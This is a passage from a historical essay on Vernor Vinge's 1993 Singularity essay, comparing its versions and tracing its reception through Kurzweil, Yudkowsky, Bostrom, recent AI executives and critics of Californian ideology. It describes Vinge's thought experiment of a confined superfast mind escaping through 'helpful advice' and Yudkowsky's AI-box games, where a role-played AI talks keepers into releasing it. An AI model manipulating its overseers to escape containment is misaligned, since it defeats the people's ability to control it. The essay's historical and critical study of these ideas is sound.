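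Readers who wanted to reply could write to the magazine's letters column, Backscatter. It appeared on page 120 of the spring 1994 issue, was absent from the summer issue, and returned on page 118 of the next one. No article listed in the spring or summer issue has Vinge or the Singularity in its title. The closest subjects are in the spring issue, which opened with Robert Rossney's "The New Old Luddites" and later ran Kelly's "Hive Mind". The magazine stayed interested in resistance to machines and in collective intelligence, but nothing in the contents lists suggests that Vinge's article started a debate among its contributors.

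### What disappeared

The magazine text survives online mainly through a transcription by the Electronic Newsstand, an early service that put magazine articles on the Internet. The transcription has many small errors. For example, it misspells Hannes Alfvén as "Alfvin" and omits the note number for I. J. Good's paper, though the copy of Vinge's article on Moravec's page includes the number. The opening sentences match both that copy and the reprint in the 2013 anthology, so the transcriber did not invent the shorter wording there. A stray word elsewhere could still be a typing mistake, so a single one is weak evidence of what the magazine printed.

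These are the main passages that are in the NASA text of Vinge's essay but not in the magazine text, with approximate word counts:

| Passage in the NASA text | Words | What the magazine text keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract | 52 | Nothing |
| How quickly new ideas now spread, with a comparison to a shock wave | 71 | The claim that ideas will spread faster |
| A fictional law against thinking machines | 23 | The claim that bans fail |
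| A dog's mind rewired as well as speeded up | 19 | The dog's mind speeded up |
| The "willing slave" who obeys Asimov's Laws | 72 | The objection to built-in rules |
| Good's Meta-Golden Rule | 86 | Nothing |
| The danger of group software in politics | 32 | The proposal for group software |
| The USENET "group mind" | 35 | General praise of the Internet |
| A waking Internet as a nightmare | 21 | Nothing |
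| Thanks to two colleagues | 27 | Nothing |

Together these passages come to about 440 words, less than a tenth of the paper. Many sentences also lost a phrase or two. Measured by length, Vinge was right to call the magazine version "slightly changed". It keeps his forecast dates, the four routes to superhuman intelligence, the claim that the Singularity will happen if it can, the warning of extinction, and every project on his list for intelligence amplification (IA).

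The missing abstract contains the essay's best-known statement, that "the human era will be ended" shortly after superhuman intelligence becomes possible. The magazine text mentions a Posthuman era, but only at the end of the first section. Both versions ask whether people can avoid the Singularity, but only the abstract asks directly whether they can guide events so as to survive.

The reprint cut the most useful detail from the thought experiment about the prisoner. In the NASA text, the fast-thinking captive gives its keepers "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. This identifies a specific danger, that the keepers might follow advice whose consequences they can't foresee. The magazine text says only that the captive finds "a way to escape", without specifying how.

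The reprint also cut Vinge's remark that a dog's mind might achieve something different if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. The remark was partly a joke, but it identified the missing step between a fast mind and a better one, though not how to take it. Without it, the magazine text contrasts weak and strong superhumanity but gives no hint of how one might lead to the other.

The "willing slave" passage was the most hopeful thing Vinge said about built-in rules. He imagined a creature with a thousand times its owner's abilities that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He thought this might lead to a universe full of "benevolent gods", and added that one of his wishes might be to become one. Without this passage, the reprint has only his argument that safe rules would make a machine uncompetitive. He rejected Asimov's idea in both versions,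 but in the NASA text he admitted that he liked it.

Cutting Good's rule about treating inferiors well affects the ethics at the end of the essay. Vinge admitted that the rule's game-theoretic payoff was hard to state, since the weaker party has nothing to offer in return. But he thought that if humans followed it, that would be some evidence that such kindness was possible in this universe. This gave his readers a reason to behave well towards animals or weaker machines before the Singularity. The magazine text still says that some ethics would apply afterwards, but its only example is a rule for telling self from others by the bandwidth between them, which gives little guidance on how to behave.

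The magazine text drops three of Vinge's remarks about the Internet, so the network seems both less powerful and less frightening. In the NASA text, he credits USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups, with helping administrators keep running computers that might otherwise collapse under their own complexity. He also says the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else does. Later he adds that even an Internet that woke up together with all humanity could look like a nightmare, and cites a novel by Michael Swanwick.

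Other warnings became blunter or disappeared. In the NASA text, Drexler agrees that superhuman minds threaten "the human status quo", a phrase missing from the magazine. In the magazine, Vinge gives a draft reviewer's warning about a "sinister elite" as his own. The magazine also cut one reason for his proposed experiments on animal embryos, that the results would interest people who study how the brain develops. The only remaining purpose was to produce animals with extra senses and unusual abilities.

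### Changes in confidence

Some of the smallest changes made Vinge sound more certain. He told the engineers that the first three routes to superhuman intelligence depended "in large part" on hardware, and that he had based his forecast "largely" on its growth. The magazine text drops both qualifications. It also shortens "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge" of a great change to "We are on the edge", and says that low-bandwidth links into the brain seem feasible, where the original said they "may be feasible".

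The reprint dropped the word "largely," which matters because the forecast is the part of the essay people can check. Anyone who read only the magazine could reasonably think Vinge based his dates entirely on the hardware trend. The original wording shows that he knew he was relying on other things as well, though the forecast would still fail if hardware stalled.

Other revisions made claims more cautious. Vinge had credited the biologist Lynn Margulis with showing that cooperation between organisms was "the" great driving force in evolution, which became "a" great driving force in the magazine. He had also told the engineers that predictions of true technological unemployment were already coming true. The magazine version changed this to something people "will see". The second change was sensible, because American employment was growing in 1993. The revisions don't consistently make the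 essay more alarming or more reassuring.

### Saving space or suiting new readers

The simplest explanation for the cuts is that the article had to be shorter. The magazine was short of money, and the contents of the winter issue end on page 129, compared with 145 in Brand's summer issue. Alternatively, Vinge or an editor may have adapted the paper for readers who were not engineers.

Adapting the essay for a magazine does explain some of the changes. Magazines rarely print abstracts, and general readers have little use for acknowledgments. Vinge had compared the Singularity to the shock in a compressible flow because it "moves closer as we accelerate". Engineers at NASA Lewis, who worked on jet engines, would have understood this immediately, but few subscribers to Whole Earth Review would have. Vinge had also asked that AI research not be "ignored or less funded". The magazine version has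 only "ignored", which makes sense for readers who didn't control research budgets.

But several of the missing passages would have suited the magazine's readers. Stewart Brand, the founder of Whole Earth, had declared that "We are as gods", which fitted Vinge's universe of benevolent gods. Brand had also helped to start the WELL, an online discussion service whose users would have recognised Vinge's description of a "group mind". The magazine often covered grassroots politics and the abuse of power, so an editor choosing material for its readers would surely have kept Vinge's comment that software for running political meetings would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

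The reprint also kept plenty of difficult material. Vinge still recommends that people and computers work together on "higher-dimensional hillclimbing problems", which are searches for the best combination of many variables through a series of small improvements. He still refers to CAD/CAM and to a connection of one megabit per second to the optic nerve. The magazine text explains none of these. Someone simplifying the paper for non-specialists would probably have started with these passages.

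The cuts make more sense as an attempt to shorten the essay without rewriting its argument. Four of the ten passages in the table were in brackets in the NASA text, and a fifth, the remark about USENET, has a closing bracket but no opening one. Bracketed asides are the easiest to cut because the sentences around them still fit together. The fictional ban and the willing slave were not in brackets, but each illustrated a point that Vinge also stated plainly.

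The list of sources also suggests that somebody trimmed the text late and rather quickly. Both versions list thirty sources, but the magazine replaces the entry for Good's untraced rule with Asimov's story "Runaround", even though its text no longer mentions Asimov or his Laws. It also still lists Frank Herbert's *Dune*, although the fictional law that the novel illustrated is gone from the text. Perhaps Vinge added the Asimov reference while revising the paper, and then he or an editor cut the passage it belonged to. A careful adaptation for new readers would probably have removed sources that the text no longer used.

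The magazine also divided the list in two. Twelve works, all nonfiction, have numbered notes. The other eighteen, including all the fiction, appear under "Other Sources" and aren't linked to any passage in the article. In his introduction, Brand praises Vinge for citing so much science fiction in a technical paper, but a magazine reader couldn't tell why most of the stories were listed. In the NASA text, a number links the discussion of immortality to Larry Niven's story about an endlessly repeating mind.

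It isn't certain who made the cuts. Brand says that Vinge revised the piece, and the magazine's policy of not interfering with its writers also suggests that Vinge made them. Changes such as "Posthuman" for "Post-Human" and "sixties" for "'60s" look more like an editor's work. Vinge kept the NASA text on his own university page, so he evidently did not think the shorter version replaced it.

Vinge's permission notice on the NASA text does not restrict commercial use, while the magazine text allows only noncommercial copying. Directly below the article, the Electronic Newsstand added a notice that the publisher owns the copyright and strictly forbids unauthorised copying, although Vinge had already permitted noncommercial copying.

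Whole Earth Review added almost nothing to Vinge's argument. Apart from Asimov's story, its changes are deletions and rewordings of what Vinge had given the engineers in Ohio. The magazine also cut his thanks to two Californians, which the NASA version includes.

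## How the essay spread after 1993

In a notice on his university page, Vinge allows anyone to copy, translate and distribute the whole essay in any medium, provided the notice stays with it. The wording is almost the same as that of the notice the Free Software Foundation, a Boston charity, puts on its own essays about sharing programs. Whole Earth Review printed the essay only in its winter issue, but anyone with an Internet account could pass the text on, and people were still doing so nearly thirty years later.

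### Telling the copies apart

Vinge also pointed readers to NASA's technical reports server, which was an awkward way to get a twelve-page essay. NASA keeps the proceedings there as a single 274-page scan, and the scanning software misread the publication number, 10129, as "IOI2Q". A plain-text copy was much easier to search, print or email.

The opening lines usually show which version a copy contains. The second sentence begins "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge" in the NASA text and "We are on the edge" in the magazine text. The permission notice doesn't reliably show the version, because the same notice, which allows only noncommercial copying, appears above both texts. Moravec's page has it above the magazine text, while two copies of Vinge (1993) have it above the NASA text. One is at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, and the other is a January 2022 printout of the personal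 web page *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, now stored on a website about MRI scanning.

Better-known transhumanists also reprinted the essay. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil put it on his website in 2001, and a later site of his has it as Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*. *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted it in 2013.

| Copy | Permission to copy | Telltale wording | Version |
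|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's page, San Diego | Any medium | "I argue in this paper" | NASA text |
| University copy, Bangkok | Noncommercial | "I argue in this paper" | NASA text |
| 2022 printout | Noncommercial | Includes the abstract | NASA text |
| Kurzweil's later site | None at the top | "I argue in this paper" | NASA text, reworded |
| Moravec's page, Pittsburgh | Noncommercial | "We are on the edge" | Magazine text |
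| *The Transhumanist Reader* | Publisher's copyright | "We are on the edge" | Magazine text with comments from 2003 |

The copy on Kurzweil's site has passages that the magazine cut, including the willing slave and Good's rule about inferiors, but many of its phrases match the magazine. For example, the prisoner is "locked in your home", where the NASA text has "confined to your house". It also cites Asimov as source 3. Vinge may have revised the full paper before he or an editor shortened it for Whole Earth Review, which would explain the magazine's stray reference to Asimov. Or he may have copied the magazine's changes into the long version afterwards. Kurzweil's introduction calls the essay an academic paper from San Diego State and mentions neither NASA nor the magazine.

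The credit line in *The Transhumanist Reader* gives the NASA title, the symposium in Ohio and the address of Vinge's university page. The text on that page differed from the one in the book. Vinge's added comments restore some of what the magazine had removed, such as Good's rule. While writing them, he reread Good's 1965 paper and found that Good had already proposed chess teams of people and computers.

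Vinge writes in his list of nonfiction that he has been told of translations into Belorussian and Punjabi. One is on a site about web hosting and the other is on a site for discount codes. Such companies often translated academic pages in the hope of getting a link from a university, which raises a site's rank in search results, so these two translations are poor evidence that people were reading the essay in either language.

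### The Extropians and Brand's clock

Enthusiasts passed on news of the Singularity through the Extropians' mailing list, which belonged to a transhumanist institute in California. Several people who commented on the essay for Hanson in 1998 used the list. Members often copied articles to it. Molloy (2001), in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, pasted in an article from Kurzweil's site because "You never know when these things might disappear from the Net". Someone else reposted the August 2001 profile of Vinge in The New York Times, which mentions his work with Global Business Network, a consultancy that Stewart Brand had helped to found near San Francisco. Some members wrote from outside California, including the novelist Charles Stross in Edinburgh and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was then in London.

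Brand returned to the subject in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), a book about a planned clock that would run for ten thousand years. In the chapter "The Singularity", he credits Vinge's novels and a 1985 afterword to them, but not the 1993 essay, which he had introduced in *Whole Earth Review*. He probably still had the essay in mind, because he attributes to Vinge the idea that the Internet might "suddenly awaken", which is close to a phrase in it.

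Brand worried less about superhuman minds than about how expecting them affects people. If nobody can know anything about the world beyond a certain date, planning for it seems pointless, and conduct that once looked reckless becomes "swift and decisive action". He feared society would split between people close to the newest technology and people who could no longer understand it. Some enthusiasts had settled on 2035 as the date of what they called the "techno-rapture". Brand called the Singularity "a frightening prospect for humanity" and assumed people would avoid it somehow, partly by warning about it early.

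This is evidence about the Californian counterculture, since the founder of its best-known catalogue treated the Singularity as something to avoid. The chapter also shows that the idea had reached the arms industry. It reproduces a slide that Tom McKendree made in 1994 at Hughes Aircraft, a Californian defence contractor, for discussions about military contracts. The slide shows a series of technologies, each more powerful and more quickly replaced than the last, so their combined power grows faster than exponentially.

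### Kurzweil's different singularity

Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to far more readers than Vinge had, but he gave it another meaning. For Vinge, the Singularity happens because superhuman intelligence takes over the work of making progress. Kurzweil started from the pace of progress and treated machine intelligence as one result of it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly.

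In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will see about twenty thousand years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800 years. Both figures depend on treating progress as a single quantity, and it isn't obvious what the unit would be.

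An exponential curve also has no singularity in the mathematical sense. It keeps getting steeper, but every point looks like every other at a different scale, so the curve can't show when the old models stop working. Kurzweil had to choose a date on other grounds, and he picked 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be about a billion times greater than all human intelligence of his own day. He expected a machine to match a human by 2029, so he allowed sixteen years for a change that Vinge had told The New York Times might take 36 hours.

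Opponents of new technology found the essay too. The Kurzweil Library's *Technotopia and the Death of Nature*, which the news site AlterNet ran in 2002, says that Vinge "first warned the scientific community in 1993". The article quotes the forecast that the human era will end. That forecast is in the abstract, so the quotation must come, directly or indirectly, from the NASA text. The article also suggests, as Vinge does not, that the public might reject genetically engineered food and robotics if people understood where they led. Kurzweil's library therefore includes both hopeful and fearful readings of the essay.

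### The issue that Whole Earth never printed

In 2002 the magazine that had reprinted Vinge's essay in 1993, by then called Whole Earth, was planning an issue devoted to the Singularity. Charles Stross announced it on the Extropians' list on 19 December, after another member reported that Esquire was running an article on Vinge's theory. In his message, headed *Vinge in Esquire*, Stross (2002) wrote that the issue was due in spring 2003 and that the invited writers included Vinge, Bruce Sterling, Cory Doctorow and Jaron Lanier. He also wrote that the magazine had run "Vinge's original essay back in 1994", so even a well-informed contributor had the year wrong and overlooked the essay's earlier appearance in Ohio.

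Alex Steffen, an environmental writer, edited the issue, but the magazine ran out of money before he could print it. *Runcible Ansible* (Langford, 2003) reported that by July 2003 the publishers had put extracts online and were asking readers to help with printing costs. The appeal failed, and on 24 January 2004 *R.I.P. Whole Earth Magazine?* (Brockerhoff, 2004) quoted Steffen's announcement that Whole Earth "is no more". Steffen listed the Singularity among the things the magazine had been first to mention in print, "or at least so the legend goes", but Vinge had used the term in Omni in January 1983, almost eleven years before it appeared in Whole Earth.

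Parts of the issue still came out in other ways. In *What happened to Whole Earth?*, Rukavina reports finding selected articles online as PDFs. Vinge probably wrote his comments in *The Transhumanist Reader* for Steffen, since he dates them to 2003 and attached them to the magazine's version of the essay. Stross put his contribution on the web, and Boing Boing publicised it in *Panopticon Singularity* on 28 January 2004.

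That essay, *The Panopticon Singularity*, uses "singularity" for something that doesn't require a superhuman mind. Stross defines it as a state in which processes outside human control determine how people behave, and says this is not Vinge's sense. His reasoning starts from the falling price of microchips. A human secret police force can grow only so large before it drains the economy, but one made up of cameras and computers can keep adding machines. Britain had one surveillance camera for every thirty people when he wrote the essay and one for every fifteen when he released it. Legislators assume that most offences go unpunished, so laws that nobody would enforce every time stay on the books, and everybody becomes guilty of something once machines can enforce them every time.

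Brand gave Vinge another Californian platform on 15 February 2007, when Vinge spoke at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco about what might happen if there were no Singularity. He thought the most likely of these futures was one he called "The Wheel of Time", a long series of disasters and recoveries. According to the foundation's account of the talk, its heroes would be archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", because they could recover lost techniques. Vinge thought the best protection was to settle people permanently beyond Earth, but he called the space programme of the agency that had sponsored his essay a "gold-plated sham".

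Brand opened his summary in *Non-Singularity scenarios* by saying that Vinge still considered a Singularity "the most likely outcome". He left out the word "non-catastrophic", which appears in Vinge's notes, and this makes the prediction sound firmer.

### What the first writers on AI risk took from Vinge

Eliezer Yudkowsky discovered the idea of the Singularity through Vinge's fiction. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which he wrote as a teenager in Chicago, he quotes a passage from the notes to Vinge's collected stories about being "precipitated over an abyss" by a straightforward extrapolation. He then supposes that once machines as capable as people design the computers, the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Unlike Kurzweil's exponential, this calculation reaches a singularity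 on a definite date, but only if no physical limit stops the doubling. Vinge said in 1998 that he did not mean that anything would become infinite.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to bring the singularity about sooner. Within a few years he came to think that a superhuman machine would be lethal unless its designers got its goals right. He kept Vinge's emphasis on greater-than-human minds but no longer believed it was impossible to predict anything about what they would do. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), he distinguishes Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's "event horizon" and Good's intelligence explosion, and complains that people mix them up. The bold forms of the first two contradict each other, since Kurzweil's followers claimed to predict the same decades that Vinge's followers called unpredictable. The institute moved to California in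 2005 and dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013, becoming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky also ran something close to a test of Vinge's imprisoned mind. In 2002 he played a confined AI in a typed conversation of at least two hours with a person who had said that nothing could persuade him to let it out. That person let the AI out, and so did a second. Yudkowsky then played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two. He did not present the games as a test of Vinge's essay, and he kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check how he won. But he had no speed advantage, while Vinge's prisoner thought a million times faster than its keepers. Three escapes in five games suggest that the weak point is the keeper's judgement, and that a clever prisoner might not need thousands of years to find it.

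Bostrom was sceptical of the word "singularity" from early on. In his 1998 comments for Hanson, he separated three things that people called the Singularity, any of which might happen without the others: very fast progress, superintelligence and the failure of prediction. By the time of *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring AI risk to a general audience, he had given up the term. He wrote that it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura and that more precise terms would be clearer.

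Much of Vinge's structure reappears under other names in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's "speed superintelligence" and "quality superintelligence" correspond closely to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. He also considers several routes to superintelligence, including biology, networks and links between brains and computers, though he thinks AI is the most likely to get there first.

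Bostrom disagreed with Vinge about control. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine with its makers' goals would not have to be less able. If he is right, the difficulty lies in specifying the goal and checking that the machine has it. This answers Vinge's point about rules well, but it only partly answers his point about competition, because checking takes time and a rival might skip it.

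### The word since 2024

Vinge died in March 2024, when AI was already front-page news. The New York Times called him an innovative novelist in its obituary headline, while Popular Science called him an author who had warned of an "AI 'Singularity'". The essay was broader than that phrase suggests, since AI was only one of Vinge's four possible routes to superhuman intelligence.

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* that June. He kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 and his own meaning of "singularity". He expects people to merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a millionfold, which resembles Vinge's hopes for intelligence amplification (IA) more than his fears about AI.

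Since then, heads of AI companies have used the word to describe the present. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a six-word story in January 2025: "near the singularity; unclear which side." In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that June, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote in January 2026 that "We have entered the Singularity", but did not say what he meant by it. Jack Clark's speech to the International Monetary Fund that October, "Inside the Event Horizon", is a related example.

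Altman keeps about half of Vinge's meaning. He expects superhuman machines, and he describes AI tools that help researchers build better AI as an early form of self-improvement, which is Good's loop. But he says the singularity happens "bit by bit", and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. For Vinge, the Singularity was the point beyond which such forecasts are worth little. Clark also treats it as a process when he speaks of its early stages. Vinge had allowed for a slow transition and hoped for one, so the gradual pace alone doesn't contradict him. The larger difference is that Altman and Clark speak as if they can tell how far along the transition is, whereas Vinge thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it.

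Brand used the image of an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing can return, when he introduced the magazine version of Vinge's essay in 1993, and again in his 1999 chapter. Neither version of the essay itself uses the image. Astronomers had made the phrase familiar long before, and Yudkowsky later made it his label for Vinge's school, so there is no reason to think that Altman or Clark got it from Brand. The image suits their description of a change that is irreversible but feels ordinary, because someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon.

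## Does the essay support the claim of a Californian origin?

Critics who link superhuman AI to California usually rely on one of three accounts, all more careful than the claim of a Californian origin. Two are mainly about computers and the Internet, and the third traces today's AI ambitions to Britain as well as America.

### Three accounts and where they point

In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that "writers, hackers, capitalists and artists" from the West Coast had defined an orthodoxy for the information age. It combined the bohemian culture of San Francisco with the industries of Silicon Valley, and promised that everybody would be "both hip and rich". Barbrook and Cameron both worked at the University of Westminster in London, and the London magazine Mute published their first version in September 1995, according to Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider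 (2023) in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*.

Barbrook and Cameron begin their story on 15 May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. According to Barbrook and Cameron, the radicals lost the larger struggle, and many of their heirs became well-paid technical workers on fixed-term contracts. These workers kept the personal freedoms of the sixties, gave up on changing society together, and came to see the market as another kind of freedom.

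That claim is about where a set of political beliefs took shape. Barbrook and Cameron do not think California invented the technology by itself. They start the history of computing with Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, which was funded by a British government grant, and insist that American taxpayers paid for most of the early Internet. They never mention Vinge. They come closest to his subject in a few lines on the Extropians, whom they call a cult that fantasises about leaving the human body to become "living machines".

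Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, summarise Barbrook and Cameron as arguing that a profound global change began on the West Coast. That argument does not show that every large idea about computers began there. Hepp and colleagues cite Alice Marwick, who studied Silicon Valley's culture, as warning against this inference. She thinks equating the ideology with the Bay Area is too simple, because people all over the world hold a romantic picture of Silicon Valley and reason from it.

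In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Fred Turner (2006) asked how computers, which many Americans in the early 1960s saw as bleak tools of the Cold War, became symbols of freedom and community by the 1990s. His answer centres on Stewart Brand and the people around the Whole Earth Catalog. Turner calls Brand a "network entrepreneur", a sociologist's term for someone who moves between separate groups and connects them. The Catalog and its successors gave hippies and engineers a place to meet and develop a common language.

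Turner disagrees with Barbrook and Cameron about the sixties. He separates the radicals who marched and organised from the "New Communalists", who founded communes and trusted technology and a change in consciousness more than politics. This second group admired the research world without first having to lose a battle, and its members were already reading Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Turner traces the development to the years after the Second World War, when cybernetics and the working habits of military research began to spread. He doesn't mention Vinge in the introduction, where he sets out this argument.

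Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres, a philosopher, published their TESCREAL paper in the journal First Monday in 2024. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to Anglo-American eugenics.

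Much of this history happened outside California. In a digest of the paper, Globaia credits the biologist Julian Huxley with popularising the word "transhumanism" in 1957, shortly before he became president of the British Eugenics Society, and places the birth of longtermism in Oxford. The Extropians are the strongest Californian link, although Max More, a co-founder of their institute, came to Los Angeles from England. Globaia names Kurzweil and Yudkowsky under singularitarianism, but not Vinge. It adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, so Gebru and Torres are not accusing every AI researcher of believing them.

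The label has its own critics. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan called it a name for loosely connected beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and questioned whether it was informative. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), published while the label was spreading but before the First Monday paper, distinguishes a concept from a conception. AI safety is a concept, and a conception is one detailed version of it, such as one in which building superhuman machines is humanity's proper destiny. Someone can reject that version and still want AI to be safe. The distinction suits Vinge, because people can ask his question about how they might survive the Singularity whether or not they welcome it.

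### Four kinds of origin, compared

| Meaning of "origin" | What the evidence shows | Is it Californian? |
|---|---|---|
| Where Vinge lived | San Diego, from graduate school onwards | Yes, but far from Silicon Valley |
| Where he first presented the essay | A hotel in Westlake, Ohio | No |
| Where its ideas came from | Nine of its 30 listed sources were Californian, mostly fiction | Mostly not |
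| Who spread it | A Sausalito magazine and a Californian mailing list, but also people in Massachusetts, Chicago and London | Partly |

The three accounts are compatible because they address different questions. Barbrook and Cameron describe how West Coast people promoted beliefs through magazines, books and conferences, and Turner describes how Brand's circle brought ideas together and passed them on. Both accounts are chiefly about who spread ideas, and the Bay Area's best claim to Vinge's essay is that people there helped spread it. Gebru and Torres study where ideas came from, and they don't trace them mainly to California.

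None of them depends on where an author first presented a paper. The Ohio symposium is therefore good evidence against the claim that the essay came out of Silicon Valley, but almost none against Turner's. Vinge's address is the easiest fact to establish and the least informative, because it would make anything he wrote Californian, whatever its subject.

The third row matters most because the claim of a Californian origin is usually about ideas. It counts fairly clearly against the claim, since the intelligence explosion and the hardware estimates both came from elsewhere. The main Californian contributor is Vinge, who combined them in San Diego and made the loss of human control the centre of the argument.

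### Technology as fate

Barbrook and Cameron attribute four main habits of mind to the Californian Ideology: technological determinism, trust in markets, distrust of the state, and optimism. Comparing Vinge's essay with each of these tests their account better than geography does.

Technological determinism is the belief that technology is the main cause of social change. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) gives the example of crediting the spread of literacy mainly to the printing press, and separates this belief from the view that change driven by technology is always progress. Vinge holds something close to technological determinism, but not this second view. He expects superhuman machines to overturn everything people do and doubts that anyone can prevent it, but he does not say that the result will be good.

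Vinge also bases the Singularity's inevitability partly on human behavior, calling it "an inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness", together with what technology makes possible. On this view, people build the machines because they are afraid that somebody else will. If competition is the cause, a change in how people compete could in principle change the outcome. Vinge rules this out by calling competitiveness "natural", but he doesn't defend that description.

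Barbrook and Cameron's counterexample to determinism was Minitel, the French online network. France's state telephone company launched it in 1981 and gave terminals to anyone willing to do without a paper telephone directory. Millions of people used it, so a government had clearly shaped how a technology entered daily life. But Minitel closed in 2012, after the Internet had overtaken it, and Vinge could have cited that as an example of competition defeating a national plan. The closure is weaker support for his claim about bans, since France was trying to build a network, not stop others from building one.

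Determinism is a poor sign of Californian influence. Barbrook and Cameron say the West Coast took much of its determinism from Marshall McLuhan, a professor in Toronto. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist who did not share the hippies' optimism, had argued in 1954 that modern technique develops by its own logic and escapes human control. Vinge's belief that a rival will get there first also drives arms races, and he could have learned it from news coverage of the Cold War.

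### Markets and competition

According to Barbrook and Cameron, the Californian ideologues thought competition would bring freedom. They quote a free-market manifesto on cyberspace that celebrates technology for replacing one monopoly after another with competition. They also complain that Kevin Kelly, Wired's executive editor, treated the "invisible hand" of the market and Darwinian evolution as the same thing. Until 1990, Kelly had edited Whole Earth Review, the magazine that later printed Vinge's essay.

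Vinge also mixes economics with evolution, but in his essay competition makes the danger hard to escape. Buyers and armies would prefer machines without safety rules because such machines could do more. Vinge expects customers to choose a dangerous product, while a person who trusted markets would expect them to punish it.

In a milder passage on the violent instincts that people inherited, however, Vinge remarks that much of that deadliness may be unnecessary today, because losers now copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He seems to think ordinary business competition has become fairly civilised. He fears that minds built on human instincts would gain great power without having absorbed that lesson. So he seems to like markets well enough among people of roughly equal ability, but to doubt that the arrangement would survive a large difference in intelligence.

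Vinge most resembles the people Barbrook and Cameron criticise when he writes about the Internet. He told the engineers that "the very anarchy of the worldwide net development is evidence of its potential," which a contributor to Wired could have written. He does not mention that the American government had subsidised the network for two decades, an omission that Barbrook and Cameron thought typical. But the remark is one sentence in a list of projects, and his forecast does not depend on it.

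### The state

Vinge thinks laws against building superhuman machines would fail even if every government on Earth were terrified and wanted to stop the work. Someone looking for Californian libertarianism will notice this first, but it differs from the libertarian argument that the state should not interfere. He doesn't call for lower taxes or lighter regulation, and he counts military advantage among the reasons the work will continue, so governments are among the competitors he is worried about.

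Vinge's practical suggestions rely on public institutions. He says existing university computer science departments could do most of the intelligence amplification (IA) projects he proposes. The story that Barbrook and Cameron criticise has an entrepreneur as its hero, but no entrepreneur appears in Vinge's essay.

Vinge also borrows a frightening joke from Drexler, who suggested that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. The West Coast enthusiasts predicted nearly the reverse. They thought information technology would shrink the state because individuals could look after themselves.

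Vinge's fiction is much more openly libertarian than the essay. "The Ungoverned" (1985) is set in a part of the American Midwest that has no government, where people pay private companies for police protection and defeat an invading state. In *The Peace War* (1984), a world authority bans advanced technology, but scattered tinkerers overtake it with small electronic devices it failed to suppress. The Libertarian Futurist Society has given Vinge its Prometheus Award more than once.

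The plot of *The Peace War* is an early version of the essay's argument that a ban only helps whoever ignores it. In the novel, the ban's failure is good news because the people who ignore it are the heroes. The essay, published nine years later, no longer treats such a failure as good news. Vinge's libertarian politics probably made him quick to believe that bans fail, but they don't explain why he came to fear what would happen next. The idea that free competition could end in human extinction is an uncomfortable one for a libertarian.

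### Optimism and the people left out

Vinge admitted to "rampant technological optimism", but said in the same sentence that he would sometimes prefer to look at the Singularity from a thousand years away. The essay shows the same mix of optimism and unease. It considers both an immortal golden age and human extinction, and Vinge finds even the golden age disturbing.

Barbrook and Cameron find "a deeply pessimistic and repressive vision of the future" beneath the Californian ideology's cheerfulness. In that future, the rich retreat behind guarded walls and everyone else does badly paid work. A gloomy essay could therefore still belong to the ideology, if it were gloomy in the same way.

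Vinge touches on Barbrook and Cameron's concern twice. He observes that truly productive work already belongs to a shrinking and "more elite" fraction of humanity, which resembles the privileged "virtual class" of technical workers they describe. He also passes on his reviewer's warning that amplifying individual people would create a "sinister elite". But he spends only about a sentence on each, says nothing about who could afford an amplified mind, and never mentions race or poverty. Barbrook and Cameron thought that the West Coast's visionaries ignored the poor people living near them, and this criticism applies to Vinge too.

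Barbrook and Cameron feared that technology would let some people dominate others, whereas Vinge mostly feared that it would leave everyone, including the rich, in the position of a chimpanzee. The two fears are compatible, and the first might well come true on the way to the second, but someone who knew only Barbrook and Cameron's account would not have predicted Vinge's fear.

### Masters and slaves

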